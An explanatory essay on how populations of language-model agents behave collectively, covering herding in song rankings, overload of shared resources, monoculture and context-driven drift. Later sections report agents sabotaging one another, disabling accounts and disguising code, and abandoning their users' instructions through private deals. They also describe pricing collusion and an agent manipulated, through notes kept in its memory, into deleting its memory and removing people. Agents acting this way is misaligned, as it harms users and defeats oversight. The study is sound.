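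People often recovered from a misleading start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether later choices matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the change averaged close to zero under strong influence. The models might still have recovered in longer runs.

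More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general benchmark score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The score's correlation with unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent world, was about −0.7 in both cases. Newer models have since surpassed all 13, so the best current models may herd less than these figures suggest. But with only 13 models, which also differ in size, training and reasoning method, it is unclear whether capability is the cause. The models that herded less also did not reliably correct themselves. These results do not settle whether capability helps agents that compete for a scarce resource.

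The comparison with people is loose because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and each had to pick exactly four. People also favoured songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a habit of reading from the top. Most of the models did not show this preference. Nobody has yet run the same task with human participants. The comparison between influenced and independent agents is much firmer, because the model, songs and personas were the same. The result held at a lower randomness setting. It also held when agents could assess 12 songs instead of 4, though divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

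Each population consisted of a single model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would herd less. There is also no correct answer about which song should win. The result would be more worrying in tasks where later agents could be plainly wrong, such as reviewing loan applications or scientific papers.

### Rules with no shortcut

Sometimes a forecaster knows the starting state exactly and no chance is involved, yet the outcome still can't be predicted without running the whole system. Cellular automata are the standard examples. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and at each step all cells update simultaneously based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. A cell is about the simplest static agent one could design. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible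 rules.

In the one called rule 110, a 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. Starting from a single 1, the first seven rows are:

```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

Each row of Rule 110 is easy to work out from the one above it. Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. For this reason, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, count it as computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds the state after a million steps faster than taking all million steps.

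How firmly this has been established depends on the definition. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines computational irreducibility and proves that if a system meets this definition, no method can compute its *n*th state faster than simulating it. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) explains that for certain automata, predicting the state after a given number of steps is "P-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that such problems have to be worked through in sequence.

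Irreducibility means that a forecast takes a lot of computation, but it is still possible. A company with an exact copy of every agent, and of the infrastructure they share, could forecast the outcome by running the copy first. With language models, that would take about as many model calls as the real deployment, and few companies have copies of other companies' agents. The case for applying irreducibility to agents is weaker than the case for chaos or path dependence, because it rests on an analogy with automata. A population of language models might well have shortcuts, and some experiments have found them.

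### What a test of one agent leaves out

Developers commonly test agents one at a time. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, argues that such tests cannot guarantee an acceptable result for the whole population. Its Proposition 1 states that in some systems the population breaks a collective rule even though every component passes its own check on every decision.

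An example from lending proves that agents can each pass a local check and still produce an unequal outcome together. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories (a "thin file"), so the bank is less certain about them. Each scoring agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that creditworthiness in both groups follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The agents subtract 2 points for a long history and 8 for a thin file, and approve scores of 45 or more. Ignoring errors in the estimates, an applicant with a long history needs a true creditworthiness of 47, which 62% of that group have. An applicant with a thin file needs 53, which 38% have. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision. They always do, so every agent passes, even though the bank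 approves far fewer people from the thin-file group.

This proves very little about populations, because the argument also works with a single agent. One lender with one scoring program would show the same gap, and a tester who compared approval rates for the two groups would find it before deployment. The disparity is therefore not emergent behaviour, and the check missed it because it measured something else. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result deliberately modest. It shows only that passing every local check does not guarantee that the collective rule holds.

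The server with delayed load reports is a stronger example. A group of three agents using it settles, but a group of four does not. Testing one agent alone gives the same result in both cases, so even a careful tester cannot predict from that test whether the group will settle. The tester also needs to know how many other agents there will be.

Language models can differ in ways that testing each one alone does not reveal. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which randomly paired agents, who remember their last few rounds, each choose one of two words and score points when they match. Four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but in groups of 24, two converged on "her" and two on "his". The outcomes differed because the models reacted differently to a history of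 matches and mismatches, which an agent tested with an empty memory does not have.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that models which each follow the rules can still fail together. Both papers are conceptual and report no experiments of their own.

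*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) provides the best evidence against the strong form of this view. Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on one small open model, that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They also asked the model outside any network, 200 times for each combination of *m* sharers among *k* followed accounts. With *k* up to 155, this took roughly two million questions per post. Using these answers, a standard theory of how cascades spread predicted the simulated cascades well, including how many initial sharers it took to start a large one.

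The theory's forecasts failed when they used only the fraction of an agent's contacts that had shared a post, and not the number. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post had at most a 1% chance of sharing it, while one that saw the same fraction, 20 of 100, had a chance between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Using an average response for each fraction, the theory wrongly predicted large cascades from a tiny number of initial sharers in networks with a few very well-connected agents. For one post on a sparse network, it missed a cascade that reached most of the agents, so no fixed correction could have repaired both errors.

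Measuring agents individually can be enough to predict what the group will do if the measurements cover every situation that the other agents will create and the forecaster knows how the agents are connected. Baumann and Starnini point out that successful prediction was to be expected in their experiment, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. An agent in one of Shimao and colleagues' committees reads pages of earlier argument, and its answer can depend on the wording. Nobody could test it 200 times on every transcript it might face, because there are too many to list.

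### Is "unpredictable" too strong a word?

A critic could accept all this and still find the word "unpredictable" overstated, because a forecaster who cannot predict a single outcome can often estimate how likely each outcome is. For example, nobody can predict a single roll of a die, but casinos know the odds.

This is a theorem for the logistic map. *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence* explains that if the starting value is drawn from any probability density, the distribution of *x* converges to the curve 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))). According to this curve, *x* will spend about 20% of its time in the lowest tenth of the range, 20% in the highest tenth and only 6% in the middle tenth. One could therefore give accurate probabilities for *x* at step 1,000 while knowing almost nothing about the starting value.

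The song experiment also had predictable features. Hashemi and colleagues measured inequality among songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song has all the popularity. Strong influence raised the coefficient in all 13 models, from 0.45 to 0.79 on average. A forecaster could therefore have told a platform worried about concentration that popularity would be very unequal, but could not have told a songwriter which songs would be the most popular.

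Larger populations can remove the uncertainty. In Flint and colleagues' word game, small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same one. The threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Chance matters less in a large group because no single early match can sway many agents. But size does not guarantee predictability. In the song worlds, an early lead lasted through hundreds of later choices, probably because the counts never expire.

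Irreducible rules can also have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of each automaton into blocks and looked for a rule that described the blocks without the details inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146 looks random cell by cell, but if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule. The result is less impressive for rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they regard as proven irreducible. The easily predictable description they found for it captures only the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row.

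The critic is largely right, and "unpredictable" is best used only for the outcome of a particular run. But an estimated distribution, which usually comes from repeated simulation, holds only for the population and conditions that produced it. In the song experiment, the weak-influence and strong-influence worlds had the same songs, models and visible counts. Sorting the list by popularity was enough to make the outcome less predictable in 12 of the 13 models, and a platform can make that change in an afternoon without changing any agent.

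## Do agents built on the same model overload what they share?

Even to estimate the odds of an overload, a forecaster has to know how correlated the agents' choices are. Agents that share a model, a prompt and a source of news might all try to use the same resource at the same time. Researchers often study this with the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994 and which is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico (*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 2025). People want to go to the bar unless it is crowded, and each person has to decide without consulting the others.

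Good reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. If everybody forecasts attendance by the same method and the method predicts a quiet night, everybody goes and the forecast is wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a simpler version, the minority game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two options and the smaller group wins. Agents with identical prediction strategies would either get stuck in cycles or leave capacity unused.

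### How a small correlation fills the bar

Suppose *N* agents each decide whether to use a resource of capacity *C*. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if agent *i* uses it and 0 if not, and let each agent use it with probability *p*. One agent's choice then has variance *p*(1−*p*). Total demand *A* is the sum of the *X*ᵢ, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs. If each has correlation *ρ*, each covariance is *ρp*(1−*p*), so

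Var(*A*) = *Np*(1−*p*) + *N*(*N*−1)*ρp*(1−*p*) = *Np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*N*−1)*ρ*].

Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of using a shared resource on any given day, and the resource has room for 60. If they choose independently, the variance of daily demand is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If the pairwise correlation is 0.1, the variance is 25 × 10.9 = 272.5 and the standard deviation is about 16.5. Assuming demand roughly follows a bell curve, it exceeds capacity on about 2% of days when the agents are independent and about 26% when they are correlated. Average demand is 50 in both cases, and a tester who watched only one agent would see it use the resource about half the time in either case.

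Adding more correlated agents barely reduces the relative variation. Among 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is 50, or 0.5% of the population. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 1,580, or 16%, almost the same share as with 100 equally correlated agents.

A shared input can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 among agents that never communicate. Suppose the news makes each agent go with probability 0.66 on half of all days and 0.34 on the rest. The agents choose independently each day, but across days their correlation is 0.16²/0.25 ≈ 0.1. Sharing a model doesn't by itself make agents correlated, because 100 copies that each toss their own fair coin are independent. Correlation can also be negative. If the 100 agents take turns so that exactly 50 go every day, *ρ* is −1/99 and demand never varies.

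Experiments with language models fit this account. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a task in which a target share of the group was meant to participate. Agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. Giving each agent a private random number brought the group's losses close to those of agents choosing independently. Ezaki and colleagues likewise found that agents all given the same warning avoided the less crowded road, while people took it.

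Agents' views of one another are also a shared input. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of one small model play six games and varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. In the El Farol game, seeing more tended to lower the group's total payoff. The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do, so they reacted together. In games where the group gains by agreeing, extra information helped or made little difference.

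### Three or four agents and one resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use the variance formula to explain why language-model agents might overload infrastructure. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent scored +1 for requesting the resource when demand stayed within capacity, or for holding back when demand exceeded it, and −1 otherwise. The agents knew the number of agents (*N*), the capacity (*C*) and recent demand, but could not communicate. Many also had a personality, such as optimist or trend-follower.

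Mori and Johnson calculated how often agents would overload the resource if each requested it at random with probability *C*/*N*, so that average demand equals capacity. Three such agents sharing one unit would overload it in 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%, and four sharing two units in 5/16, or 31.25%. In the four-agent game, smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson warn that they did not fully control the comparison between smaller and larger models, because the two sets of runs may also have differed in personalities and in the method of adding randomness. They give no confidence intervals.

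Their explanation is that agents which reason alike act together. That can't fully explain the larger models' overloads. An overload takes at least three requests, so if average demand were two, overloads could occur in at most two-thirds of rounds. The larger models' rate was 72.5%, so their agents must have asked too often on average, however correlated their requests were.

The runs in which all the agents had the same personality suggest the same conclusion. Three optimists sharing one unit overloaded it in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated by the paper's measure. Three independent agents that each asked for the unit 80% of the time would overload it about as often. If those agents always made the same choice as each other, they would overload it in only 80% of rounds, so correlation makes overloads less frequent when demand is this high. Three cautious agents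 overloaded the unit in 25% of rounds, about as often as the random agents.

The random agents are also an odd standard, because Mori and Johnson told the models to maximise their own score and not to protect the resource. Consider four self-interested agents that share two units and each request with probability *p*. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the other three does. An agent that holds back wins only if all three request. In equilibrium the two chances are equal:

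(1−*p*)²(1+2*p*) = *p*³.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65, which produces an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded slightly less often, so the scoring rule alone could explain their overloads, without a shared way of thinking.

The larger models did worse than the equilibrium, but another figure in the paper casts some doubt on that result. When Mori and Johnson sorted agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 from the four-agent runs with large models fell into a group whose members joined an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If overloads happened in 72.5% of rounds, and each involved at least three of the four agents, those agents should have averaged more than 50%, which is too high to fit the group's average. The two figures may come from different runs.

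### When capacity decides

Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps. Seven agents ran on very small, old models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received recent demand figures, and software converted its forecast into the probability that the agent would make a request. Each agent also had a "disposition", a number that set how far it followed or went against the forecast. In the more sophisticated populations, a learning rule adjusted this number, and in the most sophisticated one, the agents also formed groups. The models' weights stayed frozen, but because the dispositions changed, these learning populations are not clean examples of static agents.

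When capacity was below about half the population, the simplest agents caused the fewest overloads. When it was above about 60%, the most sophisticated agents caused almost none. Johnson attributes this pattern to bloc size. The grouping agents typically split into two opposed blocs of three and one loner. If blocs act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of their squared sizes, which here is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. The sum would be 49 if all seven agents moved together and 7 if each moved independently. A bloc of three cannot cause an overload on its own once the resource can serve three agents.

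The comparison reveals less about language models than the paper's title suggests. The simplest "agents" are coins weighted to land on "request" with probability *C*/*N*, so their average demand always equals the capacity. With seven agents and room for five, such coins overload the resource in 36% of rounds. Under the same conditions, demand from the grouping agents stays around three or four, which avoids overloads but leaves at least a fifth of the capacity idle. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap firmware. That would work only if the firmware were given the ratio of stations to cars in advance or had a suitable probability built in.

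### The same idea at the same time

Tasks with many possible answers provide better evidence that copies of a model choose alike. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes two such experiments in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with exactly the same name. Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, although they could have typed almost anything. In the other experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

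Agents that managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth did more harm than a duplicate branch name does. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that each requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours, so the total mostly reflects repeated requests rather than a huge number of jobs.

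When rivals ask more often, it makes sense for each agent to do the same, and agents on different models would have the same incentive. Anthropic reports no run that mixed different developers' models, so the queue runs do not show how much of the flood of requests came from the agents sharing a model. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these agents did, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude.

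Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared copies of one model with pairs of different models. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and some earned a reward for giving a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

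| Task | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models agree more when agreement is rewarded and less when it isn't. Ballestero and colleagues call this adjustment strategic monoculture, to distinguish it from the similarity that exists without incentives. But when trying to differ, copies of the same model still collide about seven times as often as people do. Pairing different models cuts the collisions by two-thirds, which is the clearest evidence here that sharing a model is itself part of the problem.

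The models understood the task, and their written reasoning often mentions the need for an obscure answer, but copies of a model tend to pick the same obscure answers. They could also produce alternatives. When the experimenters asked each model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Neither raising the randomness setting nor giving the models the human participants' backgrounds brought them level with people. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and newer models may do better.

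### A reserve that four copies drained

In all these games, one bad round leaves the resource intact for the next. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a resource where overuse in one round leaves less for later rounds. Four copies of a model each managed one electricity user, which had its own supply and drew on a shared reserve. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, leaving a shortfall of 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Its peak gain per round was *rK*/4, where *K* is its capacity of 60 kWh and *r* its growth rate. The experimenters changed only *r*.

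The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and condition. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. The prompt said that heavy use could reduce future capacity but did not tell them to preserve the reserve. When the peak gain was at least 11 kWh, the reserve held up. When it was 9.17 kWh, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs.

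The shortfall in the worst condition was 1.83 kWh per round, so each agent needed to give up just under half a kWh, or about 5% of its night-time demand. The rules allowed agents to switch off some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a common plan would have sustained the reserve.

Selfish agents could also have sustained the reserve. In the calculation, they preserve it if each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, but if it counts for only 90%, they drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, though the experiment doesn't show whether they planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. It also doesn't show whether four different models would have saved the reserve, because no run mixed models.

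### When copies disagree

All this might suggest that agents should differ as much as possible, but some situations reward sameness. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Leaving pays 1. If *W* investors leave, staying pays

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. The factor 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave. When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 leave, and 0.79 if 29 leave. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to stay and also for everyone to leave. This holds for any *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77.

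The experimenters gave 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 the same prompt, with the randomness setting at zero. The copies calculated the break-even number of withdrawals almost perfectly but disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to settle on the better outcome and stayed, while others assumed the worst, or treated both choices as equally likely, and left. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to make the copies reason differently.

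These copies coordinated poorly, whereas those of Ballestero and colleagues matched each other very well. This is probably because "name a city" has an obvious answer for a model trying to match another copy of itself, while the fund decision has two defensible answers. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* helped. All of them concluded that the others would leave below some cut-off, and the group behaved much as theory predicts.

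Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. These investors converged on a sharp cut-off near *θ* = 0.56. But when the fund could default and pay nothing, they left far too often, even though the average return was unchanged. Each default lowered a program's estimate of the value of staying, and a program that had stopped staying seldom got the returns that would have corrected its estimate. The Q-learners therefore coordinated well, but on a bad outcome, whereas the language models failed to coordinate despite reasoning soundly. Only the language-model results are evidence about static agents, because the Q-learners were still in training.

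### Do more capable agents do better?

The idea that cleverer agents might use a shared resource less efficiently is older than language models. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* cites a 2007 study by Rand and Stonedahl, in which more computational effort was associated with less efficient use of the resource. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found something similar in a task where agents could help one another without any loss to themselves. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 scored 44.6% on a measure of efficiency, compared with 95.4% for groups running on the smaller o3-mini. In other experiments, the more capable agents did better or the results were mixed.

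| Source | Task | Comparison | Result for the more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and Johnson | Request a scarce resource | Larger and smaller models | Worse, but not fully controlled |
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | Help others at no cost | o3 and o3-mini | Worse |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Conserve a reserve | High and low reasoning effort | Much better for Gemini, no clear change for GPT or Grok |
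| Ballestero and colleagues | Differ from a copy | Reasoning and other models | Better |
| Anthropic | Build a game in one code repository | Newer and older Claude models | Better at merging work |

More capable models also herded less in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of options. An agent that has to name a different city from its copy can succeed on its own by picking at random from a long list, and thinking longer may help it find that method. An El Farol agent has only two options, and its copies can infer whatever it infers from recent attendance. If they all act on that inference, it becomes false.

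Incentives also differ. Under Mori and Johnson's scoring rule, agents that pursued their own scores perfectly would still cause overloads in 57% of rounds, so greater skill gives them no reason to approach the random agents' 31%. Similarly, in the road network with a shortcut, GPT-4o agents made every journey slower when they pursued their self-interest better. With the energy reserve, a far-sighted selfish agent would conserve, so more careful reasoning can lead agents to do so. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level dropped from 46% to 10%.

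Anthropic's coding agents also had a shared forum and could see when their work conflicted, while Mori and Johnson's agents saw only attendance figures and their own results. Communication doesn't guarantee success, since the o3 agents could send messages too. Agents can also get good results without learning to work together. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their code mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

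Finally, "more capable" means something different in almost every row of the table. It can mean a larger model, a newer one, or the same one with more time to think. A newer model may coordinate better because its developer trained it differently, not because it is smarter. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same software, 98% of runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, but Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out first. Anthropic concluded that the ability to carry out a task is separate from the disposition to get along with others. If so, high scores on tests of individual ability are little help in predicting what a hundred copies of a model will do to a shared queue.

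## Can agents with fixed weights still change their behaviour?

A hundred copies of a model may begin to behave differently as each builds up its own history, even though their weights stay the same. After an hour's work, an agent's context may contain its instructions, its own earlier output, error messages, notes it saved and messages from other agents.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that models' stated beliefs and behaviour shifted as text accumulated in their context. Debate and persuasion caused large shifts early on, while reading caused small shifts that grew with the length of the material. In a population of agents, much of the text each agent reads comes from other agents, and some of it responds to what that agent did earlier.

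### One loop, step by step

Suppose two copies of a model share a server, and neither has any information about the other. Agent A has to rewrite a program in Rust, and agent B has to rewrite the same program in TypeScript.

1. A installs its Rust version and leaves it running.
2. B arrives to install the TypeScript version and finds a Rust program it did not expect. B's task is to have TypeScript running, so it stops the Rust program and starts its own. It also adds a script that will do this again if the Rust program comes back.
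3. A checks its work, finds it stopped and restarts it. Seconds later it stops again. A's context now contains evidence that something keeps removing its work, so A protects its program and looks for the cause.
4. B finds that its script no longer works, and now has the same kind of evidence about A.

A's weights are the same at step 3 as at step 1. A fresh copy of A given the same text would probably react in much the same way. But a tester who started A on an empty server would never see that text, because it exists only after B has responded to A.

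Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write this kind of loop as two equations:

*h*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ(*t*+1), *d*ᵢ(*t*+1))

(*d*₁(*t*+1), …, *d*ₙ(*t*+1)) = *φ*ₜ(*h*₁(*t*), …, *h*ₙ(*t*))

Here *h*ᵢ is agent *i*'s internal state, *e*ᵢ is what it observes of its surroundings and *d*ᵢ is what it receives from the other agents. In the second equation, what each agent receives depends on the states of all the agents a moment earlier. Freezing the weights fixes only *f*ᵢ, the one term in the first equation without a time index.

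### A preference that appears on the third move

Such a loop can create a preference that no agent had at the start. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with an earlier version of the word-matching game. In it, 24 copies of one model picked from a list of names, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The prompt showed each agent its last five rounds and did not mention a wider group.

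Groups of agents running on each of four models settled on a single shared name when they had ten to choose from. The experimenters measured how quickly this happened in 40 trials per model. They then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models showed a detectable preference with an empty memory in at least 5,000 trials, yet the groups favoured one letter in full runs. The table shows how one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, responded to different memories.

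| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played Q, partner played M | 95% |
| It played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |

After a single mismatch, the agent almost always copied its partner, whichever letter the partner chose. After two mismatches, it went back to M 85% of the time (fourth row) but to Q only 45% of the time (fifth row). An agent that treated the letters alike would have gone back to each equally often. Averaged over the eight most likely two-round memories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. This preference is slight, but every agent that plays M also adds an M to its partner's memory.

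A round with two letters has four possible outcomes, so a five-round memory has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. With ten names, it has 100⁵, or ten billion. Testing an agent with an empty memory covers one situation, which each agent is in only once, before its first round. With two letters, a tester could easily have tried all 16 two-round memories and found the bias.

Established conventions could also be fragile. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name, and measured how many it took to convert the whole group. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough.

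Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that none of this has to be spontaneous. They showed the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code reduced an agent's options after each match, which made further matches on the same name more likely.

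In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the trimming rule is a standard part of the game. When they asked the models, every response assumed a single opponent. If agents had stuck with their first successful name, different pairs would have ended up using different names, so textbook knowledge of the two-player game doesn't explain agreement across the group.

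The experiment did not control the models' training data, but that matters much less here than it would if the question were whether agents invent conventions as people do. Wherever the agents' tactics came from, the lean towards M was undetectable with an empty memory and clear after two rounds. The trimming rule can't explain the asymmetry in the table either, because after two mismatches there has been no match for it to act on. The experiment is weaker evidence about mixed populations, since each group consisted of copies of one model and the pairings were random.

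### Three copies and one server

Anthropic ran a three-agent version of the loop between A and B, with 120 episodes per model. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite a Python program in another language. Each copy had instructions to use a different language, and nobody had told them about one another.

With every model, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

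- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one gave up
- truce, where all of them agreed to a resolution
- unsettled, where the conflict was still going when time ran out

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5, at the other extreme, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. In many of the successful episodes across models, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result. These contests were peaceful, but agents gave up their users' instructions under a deal the users had never seen.

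The tasks were incompatible from the start, so some conflict was inevitable. But a test of one copy would have missed the form the conflict took, because an agent working alone has no rival program to shut down. The episodes also show that agents with the same weights and the same starting point can reach quite different outcomes, presumably because small early differences gave them different things to react to.

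It is harder to say how much of the sabotage came from the agents reading one another's actions and how much from the powers they had been given. Some agents could revoke the others' access to the server, and Anthropic reports no comparison with agents that lacked such powers. It also reports no comparison with agents that knew about one another in advance or ran on models from different developers.

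### Prices on a public board

Anthropic's pricing game shows the same kind of loop without sabotage. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, known as a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

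Matching competitors' prices can be sensible for a seller that remembers earlier rounds. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 25 × 4 = 100 per round. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 takes every customer and earns 399, but only for one round if the others then match it. If the undercutting continues, everyone's profit falls towards zero. An agent that can see several rounds of prices can learn that the gain from undercutting doesn't last, whereas an agent tested on a single round earns more by undercutting.

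Anthropic calls the result collusion, but equal prices alone do not establish that. Sellers with identical costs would also end up with equal prices, slightly above the wholesale price, if they competed fiercely. Anthropic does not say what price the agents matched at or how many times it ran the game. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence, but the agents needed the private channel to reach it.

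### Notes that outlast a conversation

Agents that save notes carry their history from one conversation to the next. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six such agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. At every turn, the surrounding software, OpenClaw, added a set of files to each agent's context, including operating instructions that the agent could edit.

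The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, had the same weights but different histories. When a researcher asked each of them separately to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to manipulate them. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher. Reading Doug's message had changed Mira's policy, arguably for the better.

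Another agent, Ash, was easier to deceive when its context was empty. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the underlying account was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash deleted its own memory files on the researcher's orders. So testing an agent with an empty context can make it look more dangerous than it is in use, as well as safer.

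Outsiders can also use an agent's notes to change its behaviour. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later edits led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

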